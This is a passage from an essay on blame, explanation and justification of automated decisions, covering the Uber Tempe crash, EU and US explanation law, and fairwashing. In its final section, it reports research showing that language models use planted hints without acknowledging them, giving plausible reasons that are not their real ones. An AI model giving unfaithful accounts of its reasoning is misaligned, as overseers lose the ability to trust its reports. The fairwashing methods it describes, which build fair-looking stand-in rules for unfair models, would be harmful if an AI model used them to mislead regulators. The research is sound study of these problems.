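Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that courts often care less about what the doctor knew than about what he should have known. The formula can use the probabilities a competent doctor would have had, but someone must first decide what competence requires. Their definitions also leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was clearly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision also means considering what else he could have done.

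In Tempe, the evidence about what Uber could have foreseen came mostly from the company's records and interviews with its staff. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered this situation. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Researchers had also known for decades that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

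The evidence against Vasquez was strong too. She looked down towards the place where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes, and she was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

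The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged only one of these parties. Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded, without giving reasons, that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She also thought the video of the collision probably misrepresented events, and recommended that an expert work out what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent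 homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*.

The operator was convicted and the company paid. Both outcomes may be defensible, but no explanation of the car's behaviour could have determined either, because they depended on standards of care and on what prosecutors thought they could prove.

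### The responsibility gap

In Tempe there was a person at the wheel, but in other cases there may be no one to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Because their behavior depends on what they have learned, their makers and users may be unable to predict or control it, and then it seems unfair to hold any of them responsible.

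Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think that explanations can often close the gap that arises when nobody seems responsible for a harm. In their example, a company's automated hiring system rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. The developers and the company may have tested the system properly and been unable to foresee this result. It might be the least biased system anyone could build. So many people contributed to it that it is also hard to single one out. Baum and colleagues still want somebody to be responsible, because people who can expect blame take more care and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, seems entitled to an apology.

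Their remedy is to leave the final decision to a manager called Herbert and to give him an explanation of each recommendation. The argument depends on a common view in philosophy that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing in the morally relevant sense. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But if he has good grounds for trusting the system and is given no explanation, he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is in a position to know this if an explanation shows that her race counted against her. Even if the explanation lists only her university, hobbies and postcode, he has reason to be suspicious and to check how the system rates similar candidates.

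Baum and colleagues add a case in which Herbert disagrees with the system. He has put April among his top three candidates, and the system has not. It may be biased, or it may have picked up that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons he cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. (They concede that the track records of Herbert and the system could sometimes settle the matter.)

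The argument is convincing within its limits, but the explanation lets us fairly blame Herbert because it changes what he knows, not because it reveals who was to blame. This works only if the explanation is faithful and Herbert can use it, and tests of explanation methods guarantee neither. If the explanation omits April's postcode, the records will still show that Herbert received an explanation and approved the decision, and he may be blamed for missing something that nobody showed him.

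He also needs time to act on the explanation. The Uber car sounded its alarm a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for any explanation to help Vasquez. Baum and colleagues accept that for self-driving cars it may be better to leave the responsibility gap open, if the cars are clearly safer than human drivers and there is no time to explain the situation when handing over control.

### Moving the blame

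The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more suspicious of putting a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it, and so protecting the technology and its makers.

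Vasquez fits this description in part. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her situation to respond instantly. This seems a little generous to her, because the NTSB found that she would have had seconds to react if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and then taken away the colleague who might have kept her alert.

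Gabriel Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations can make such shifts worse. People may see a system that explains its decisions as an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. They may also blame the people the system makes decisions about, such as patients, because an explanation seems to give those people control. The letter about Ben's debts could have this effect. If he applies again without paying them off, the second refusal will look like his fault, although his postcode would still be decisive.

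*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on the first of these worries. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether used cars cost more or less than $15,000. For each of twelve cars, they made an initial judgement, received an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. The AI was a real model with 98% accuracy, but the researchers tampered with some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. For 102 participants, each recommendation came with a SHAP explanation. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they thought it was for the outcome.

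People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent (a correlation of 0.23). People who found it more transparent held it much more responsible (0.63), and those who held it more responsible more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one (0.32). In Matschak and colleagues' statistical model of these relationships, transparency had a direct effect of −0.26 on such mistakes, which suggests that it helped people catch the AI's errors. But it also had an indirect effect of +0.43, about half through trust in the AI's competence and half through holding the AI responsible, so its net effect was to increase these mistakes (+0.17). The researchers conclude that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, partly by making them feel that the AI is responsible for the outcome.

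The evidence for the first step of this chain is weak. The correlation between receiving explanations and holding the AI responsible was only 0.10, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent the AI seemed or how responsible people held it. Participants rated both after the task, so some may have held the AI responsible because they had followed it so often. The task also differed from a real accident in that nobody was harmed, and the people rating responsibility were the users themselves, not a victim or a court.

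Elish worries that outsiders put too much blame on the nearest human, whereas these users put more responsibility on the machine. Both could happen in the same case. An operator who feels that the machine is responsible may check it less carefully and then take the blame when it fails.

### Investigating without blaming

Aviation separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air-accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. The two goals conflict because the pilots, mechanics and manufacturers who know most about what went wrong will say less if their answers could get them fired or imprisoned.

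The NTSB, which also investigates air accidents, applied the same principle in Tempe. Its regulations describe its inquiries as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Uber was a formal party to the investigation, supplied a comprehensive set of data, and changed its system. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, and it no longer pauses before emergency braking. Volvo's own braking system now stays on, and for a time Uber went back to putting two operators in each car.

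The separation is far from complete. The ban covers civil suits for damages but not criminal trials, and the police can collect their own evidence. In Tempe they obtained the records that showed what Vasquez was streaming. The NTSB also has to state a probable cause, and most readers will take a sentence that names one person's failure as a verdict on that person. Such an inquiry also doesn't compensate the victim, so it can only work alongside another system for deciding who pays.

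### Making someone pay

A law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU recently revised its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the new directive extends the rules to AI and other software and lets people claim for psychological harm.

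The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which may be impossible if the product contains a black-box model. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes two ways the directive helps claimants, which are access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions. Suppose a care robot drops a patient. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If it complies but the technology's complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. As an example of such difficulty, the directive's preamble describes a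 claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. It may be able to do so without explaining the model, for instance by showing that someone had tampered with the robot. But when the model's behavior is the issue, the company that built it now has to explain that behavior, and it has a better chance of doing so than the patient. A company may lose because it kept no useful logs.

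As of early December 2026, no court has applied the new rules, because they cover only products put on the market or into service after 8 December. (The original text gave a date one day later, which the EU has corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.) Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). That could matter a good deal for AI systems that developers keep retraining.

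The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that many were not moving towards implementation. The directive does not allow states to set stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers, but Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still predicts some differences in procedure, and says that courts will take time to clarify how the rules work in practice. Since a directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has put it into national law, an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait longer to benefit from the presumptions.

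The directive would not help Ben, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on someone's fault, which could have included discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a model therefore has to rely on other laws, which usually require the claimant to prove that the lender did something wrong.

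## When does an explanation justify a decision?

An account of how a lender's model reached a decision is not enough to prove that the lender did something wrong. It can identify every cause correctly without giving any reason that justifies the decision.

*Justifiability and AI* gives the example of an invented system for allocating donated organs. The system is simple, anyone can read its rules, and it weighs factors that most people would accept. But it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. A patient who lost his place because of his car could get an accurate explanation, and it would show that the decision was indefensible.

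The paper relies on a philosophical distinction between *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, and *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, John suspects he has caught a disease that spreads through blood. He gives blood for the first time because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains why he donated but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

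A model has no motives, but people ask about its decisions much as they ask about a person's. Müller observes that someone who asks why a bank's computer rejected her credit card application wants a justification as well as a cause. Telling her that her score was 0.4 gives her only a cause.

### What a justification needs besides the model's workings

A model can be very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the model to predict something they can measure. Huang and Grote mention a case in which developers used health costs as a measure of health needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Shapley values for such a model could correctly show what raised or lowered a patient's predicted cost, but not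 that cost was a bad target, because that depends on what the prediction is for.

The inputs to a decision also need to be justified. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and a hiring system rejected him after a personality test. This led to a lawsuit on the grounds that the test was irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Even a relevant input can be unacceptable. The postcode in Ben's application may help predict who repays, but if people of one ethnic group live mostly in the unfavoured areas, using it may also penalise them for where they live.

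Whoever makes the decision must also have the authority to make it in this way, and accuracy alone does not provide that authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people speak and organise but angered the public because a handful of companies set the rules. Abiri treats legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it use it rightfully. On this account, people are more likely to accept a system if they can see who wrote its rules, follow the reasons for them and have disputed decisions credibly reviewed. This is a good guide to when people will accept a system but a weaker one to when they should, because people have often accepted authorities that treated them badly.

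Finally, the decision has to be right for the person concerned. The lender's rule is no less defensible if a clerk mistypes Ben's postcode, but the resulting refusal is unjustified even under that rule.

### Do people have a right to an explanation?

Many philosophers and lawyers defend a right to an *explanation*, even though an explanation alone doesn't provide everything a justification needs. The most influential defence comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to look after her own interests when an institution has power over her. That person needs to know the institution's rules so that she can plan ahead, and how it applied them to her so that she can object to a mistake. If she has no idea why a lender refused her, for example, she can't plan her next application or contest an error in the decision.

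Another argument starts from what institutions owe the public. Huang and Grote cite Reuben Binns, who holds that institutions should be able to justify their rules and decisions by "common principles" rather than by controversial claims that some citizens could reasonably reject. Philosophers call this requirement *public reason*. A welfare office could meet it with a rule that prioritizes families with young children, but not with a rule based on one religion's view of who deserves help. The philosopher Seth Lazar extends a similar duty to companies whose systems determine what people may know and have. As Abiri reports, Lazar thinks these companies owe the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to judge whether they govern legitimately.

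These arguments support different demands. To advocate for himself, Ben needs to know what counted against him. Public reason would also require the lender to justify counting those things at all.

Even a complete list of the factors in a decision may not help the person it affects much. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that a rule can be visible and still make no intuitive sense, because machine learning picks up statistical patterns whether or not anyone can explain them. Suppose a lender discloses that it marks down people who fill in the form entirely in capital letters, because such applicants have defaulted more often. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody can tell from it whether capitals are a sign of carelessness, a stand-in for age or schooling, or a fluke in the data. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a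 model and why they made their choices, since a description of the finished rule leaves this out.

Their objection shows that disclosing a rule is not enough to justify a decision, but no one can ask what the capital letters have to do with repaying a loan unless the rule is disclosed.

Other critics say that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than the officials they replace, who seldom fully explain their decisions. Grote himself has argued elsewhere, with a co-author, that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use an explanation properly. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) suggests, as a compromise, treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless there are good reasons to override it, as there may be in an emergency that leaves no time to explain.

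*Justifiability and AI* goes further and argues that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a system. The red sports car shows that it is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary, the paper cites paracetamol, which doctors have trusted for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials and credible regulators support its use. The paper also compares a model to a trial judge. An appeal court examines whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved her. On this view, people need a justification for an automated decision, and a reliable model that has one deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

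The paper is right that an explanation is not enough to justify a decision, but its case that a decision can be justified without one is weaker. Paracetamol has to relieve pain safely, and a trial can test whether it does. But some standards for decisions about people concern how the decision is made. The paper allows that we may want a patient's race never to affect their place in an organ queue, whatever the consequences. The order of the queue doesn't show whether a model meets that standard, so someone has to find out what affects the model's rankings.

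Another of the paper's examples supports the same conclusion. In a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients, and it turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, the rule fails to select the sickest. We need to know the cause of the difference before we can say whether the policy was justified. The paper also concedes in a footnote that an appeal court would care about a trial judge's motives if she had taken a bribe.

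So a justification often needs some causal explanation as evidence, though not necessarily a separate one for each person. The hospital could investigate its measure of sickness once for all its patients.

### What European law requires

Scholars argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a "right to explanation", a phrase it never uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful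 information about the logic involved". The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in the preamble, which is not binding in itself.

They also disagreed about whether Article 22 applied to a company that produces a score and leaves the decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about a woman to a third party, which then refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. If that argument were accepted, neither company would have had to give her a proper answer, because a lender that buys a score usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

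The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

Much of this judgment concerns justification more than explanation. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an agency may not produce such a score unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises scoring must require suitable statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and measures against discriminatory effects. The German rules quoted in the judgment also require the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant, and they forbid scores calculated from addresses alone. Ben's lender would satisfy the address rule, because it uses his income and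 debts as well as his postcode.

The CJEU considered the content of an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. About its method, the agency told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

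An expert advising the Austrian court thought that CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a whole year, so that CK could check its account.

The judges in Luxembourg instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data the process used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. They added that the Austrian court might find it enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling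 her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A company that claims information is a trade secret must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

The words "actually applied" in the judgment therefore require the company to give the real causes of its decision. The judges said that the main purpose of this information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. But Article 15 doesn't oblige the company to argue that its principles are good. The letter that tells Ben only about his debts looks inadequate under this standard, because it leaves out his postcode, which the model also used.

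Article 22 covers decisions that are *solely* automated, so it may not apply if a bank employee weighs a model's score with other evidence and decides for herself. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, can apply to such cases. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation.

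"Main elements" could mean the factors that led to the decision or the grounds that are supposed to support it, and Article 86 does not specify which. It is also unclear when people can start to rely on the article. Most of the EU AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Act's *Entry into force and application*. But amendments published in July 2026 postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and most other uses that Article 86 covers, so people may not be able to rely on it before then.

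### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law has required reasons for denying credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must send an *adverse-action notice*, which either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that he can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you failed to reach the qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary requires the reasons to match factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a "reason" in this law is a cause of the decision.

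The commentary allows different methods of choosing the principal reasons, and the choice can change what Ben learns. One method compares him with people who only just got credit, while another compares him with all applicants. After his pay rise, Ben scores 0.4. The people who only just pass, with 0.5, have high incomes, high debts and favoured postcodes, so he differs from them only in his postcode. The second method can give a different result, for example if half of all applicants have low debts and half live in favoured postcodes. For someone with Ben's income, low debt adds 0.4 and a favoured postcode adds 0.1, so he falls short of the average by 0.2 on debt and by 0.05 on postcode. A lender that gave only one reason could therefore accurately cite his postcode under the first method or his debts under the second.

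| Law | What the person can learn | Must the explanation defend the decision? | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | How the organisation actually used her data to reach the result | No, but other duties require accuracy and protection against discrimination | Human intervention, a chance to state her view, and a right to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear | None in the article itself |
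| US credit law | The main factors that counted against her | No | None in the notice, but a separate law lets her dispute errors in her credit report |

### Grounds for a challenge, or advice for next time?

The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, and it suggests that a counterfactual may be enough. Huang and Grote tested whether counterfactuals can do this. For them, a decision is contestable if a person has enough information to demand that it be revoked, or at least reviewed, corrected or run again. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to justify a review. Overturning the decision would require proof that it was wrong.

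Either low debt or a favoured postcode would have got Ben the loan in his second application, so what he can do with an explanation depends on which counterfactual he gets. The one about debt is good advice, but it gives him no grounds for a challenge, because a lender may reasonably consider debt. The one about his postcode is poor advice if he cannot move house, but it could be grounds for a challenge if the lender should not judge people by their neighbourhood.

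Huang and Grote find this pattern more generally. Advice has to concern things people can change, such as their savings or qualifications. The features a decision-maker must not use, such as race, gender and age, are mostly ones people cannot easily change, so one counterfactual will rarely serve for both recourse and a challenge.

Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that would alter the result. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji, and the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue, surely correctly, that he should be able to challenge the decision on this ground even though a similarity measure ranks the extra year as the smaller change. But he can do so only if someone tells him that his race affected the result,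 and the employer has an obvious interest in telling him about the experience instead.

Ruling out discrimination can take a great many counterfactuals. A woman who isn't white might be rejected by a model that would also have rejected her as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have accepted a white man. Checking race and gender separately would miss this. With *n* features that the model should not use, the number of combinations to check is

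$$2^n - 1$$

even if each feature has only one alternative value. That makes 3 combinations for two features and 1,023 for ten.

Even checking them all would not be enough if the model has no field for race. Changing an applicant's race would then not change the output, even though the model might be using a postcode or school name as a proxy for race. Someone would have to suspect the postcode, change that instead, and show separately how closely it correlates with race.

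Even the right counterfactual may need support from facts outside the model. The counterfactual that mattered for Behm was that he would have got an interview if he had done better on the personality test. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another candidate with the same illness and counterfactual might have none.

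A person can also object that a generally sound pattern does not fit her case. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue and puts Yaojun at high risk because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between his diet and fatigue doesn't hold. The counterfactual about his diet lets him raise this objection if he knows enough medicine to see its relevance. The objection would not prove the prediction wrong, since thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue, but it is a good reason for a doctor to review the prediction.

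Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain mistakes in the data. A bank turns down Aisha's mortgage application because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She will spot the error if the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the mortgage and she knows that hers is already below it, but not if it tells her about her deposit instead. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants the data it holds and ask whether it is correct. People in Europe can already demand to see their data, and the judges in CK's case treated this right as separate from the right to an explanation.

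A counterfactual on its own is usually advice. It becomes grounds for a challenge when it concerns something the decision-maker should not have relied on, or when the person knows something about herself that makes the model's pattern doubtful. Huang and Grote propose letting her ask the model a limited number of her own "what if" questions, because the company cannot know everything about her. Case workers who know the law and the subject would help her choose the questions. Without a limit, someone could use the answers to reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people.

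This would make contesting a decision considerably more expensive than sending an automatic letter, and Huang and Grote don't say how much expense is reasonable. But Ben would need to ask only one question, about his postcode, and a lender that followed the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would already have told him that the model used it.

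## Are the reasons given for a decision the real ones?

A lender that has to tell Ben why it refused him has an incentive to give a reason he will accept. He may complain to a regulator if it cites his postcode, but if it cites his debts, he will probably accept the decision and try to pay them off. Rationalisation is giving an acceptable reason when the real grounds were different. Demanding justification makes it more tempting, because an institution that never has to explain its decisions has no need to disguise its reasons.

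*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding blame as one motive for choosing a convenient explanation. In one of its examples, a bank that favors a demographic group for no good reason could hide this by telling a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income.

Institutions can rationalise without intending to. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not tested whether theirs was faithful or had assumed it was. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented. If a lender's staff try one method after another until the output looks sensible, they will end up with acceptable reasons that may not be the real ones.

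### A fair-looking stand-in for an unfair model

Suppose a regulator asks whether the lender treats neighbourhoods equally. Of the eight possible applicants, the model approves two of the four in favoured postcodes but only one of the four in unfavoured ones. The lender could instead describe its model with any of several simple stand-in rules.

| Rule | Decisions that match the model's | Approved in favoured postcodes | Approved in unfavoured postcodes |
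|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Approve high incomes | 7 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Approve high incomes with low debt | 7 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Approve high incomes in favoured postcodes | 7 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The three stand-ins match the model equally well, but two of them make the lender look perfectly fair and one makes it look worse than it is. The rule about high incomes with low debt would suit the lender best, because it also fits the letter the lender sent Ben. The only applicant this rule gets wrong has a high income, high debts and a favoured postcode, and Ben is unlikely to learn what the lender decided for that person.

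Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a program can find such rules automatically. They trained one model to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000 a year, and another to predict which offenders in Florida would reoffend. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short lists of if–then rules that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

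Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, *K* is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for long lists. Raising β makes the rules look fairer, but they usually match the model less often.

On the census data, the model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The best stand-in agreed with 90.8% of the model's predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. Sex was the second most important input to the model but ranked last in the stand-in. In predictions of reoffending, the racial gap fell from 17 points to 8, though the stand-in agreed with only 74.8% of the model's predictions.

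The program could also produce explanations for individuals. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women whom the census model had classed as low earners and whose closest matches in the data included a clear gap between men and women. For every woman, the program found a rule list that gave her the same result but had no gap among those matches.

Agreement of 74.8% is not impressive, because even a rule that refused everybody would match five of the lender's eight decisions and treat all neighbourhoods alike. Later results are stronger. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used four datasets and required each stand-in to be at most half as unfair as its model. Agreement was still above 92% on the census data, 81% on reoffending, 96% on a bank's marketing campaign and 90% on credit card defaults.

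A misleading stand-in fitted to one group of complainants agreed with the model about as well on new people, and even with the predictions of different models. The researchers had expected that it might do worse on new people, which would have revealed that it was misleading. Stand-ins that weren't designed to look fair agreed only slightly better, so an auditor can't identify a misleading one by its low agreement. The researchers suggest calculating how widely unfairness varies among all the stand-ins that agree well enough with the model. In the lender's case, the gap ranges from zero to 50 percentage points, so a regulator who did this calculation would know that no single rule in the table is evidence of fairness.

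### Choosing among true explanations

The misleading stand-ins get some decisions wrong, but Ben's letter contains no false statement. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that being free to choose among explanations is enough to defeat their purpose when the two sides have opposing interests. A developer and a doctor who want a better diagnostic system will both look for the most informative explanation. But a bank and an applicant it has refused have different aims, because she may use the explanation to challenge the decision.

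The bank can choose among many explanations for the same decision. When Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction about the same person, one method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve inputs, and another attributed the largest share to the ninth. On a standard credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, a common kind of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every applicant. The bank can also adjust a method's settings, change the reference population, or pick a slightly different model. In one test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each.

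Repeated dealings normally discourage this sort of selection, because clients stop trusting an expert whose explanations keep turning out to be wrong. But a loan applicant usually gets one letter and has no way to test it.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot provide the transparency the law is meant to secure, partly because a complicated model has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. The point about uniqueness holds for attributions, since there is no single correct way to divide a score among inputs. But there is a definite answer to whether Ben would have got the loan with a different postcode. The lender's advantage comes from choosing which question to answer. That advantage shrinks if Ben can choose the question, or if a regulator makes the lender commit to a method and a reference population before it sees any applications. A legal duty to describe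 the procedure actually applied also narrows the lender's choice.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Training can affect a language model's explanations of its own answers much as the fear of losing customers can affect a company's explanations. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can tell whether a reason sounds good, but usually not whether it produced the answer, so training rewards good-sounding reasons whether or not they are the real ones.

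Researchers can use a *hint test* to check whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. They then ask again with a cue added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the cue probably caused the change. The researchers then read the explanation to see whether it mentions the professor's remark or gives only other reasons for choosing C.

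The test goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues found that language models often argued plausibly for a wrong answer that a cue had suggested, without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran it on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models also often used a cue without mentioning it.

A single changed answer is weak evidence that an edit to the prompt caused the change, because language models sometimes change their answers for no reason. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare repeated responses before and after each edit. In their evaluation, they count an edit as a cause only if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant only if the change is 15 points or less.

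Hint tests have become less informative as models have improved. Mayne and colleagues point out that the tests depend on models following the hint, which stronger models do less often, so there are fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

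Good results on hint tests may also be a poor guide to results on other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The natural causes of a model's behaviour are more varied than the ones researchers plant. In one of Karvonen's cases, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy. Few researchers would have thought to plant that cue. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their pipeline on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

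Training on natural cases seems to carry over better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts. The models also became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answers, although this training had included no hints.

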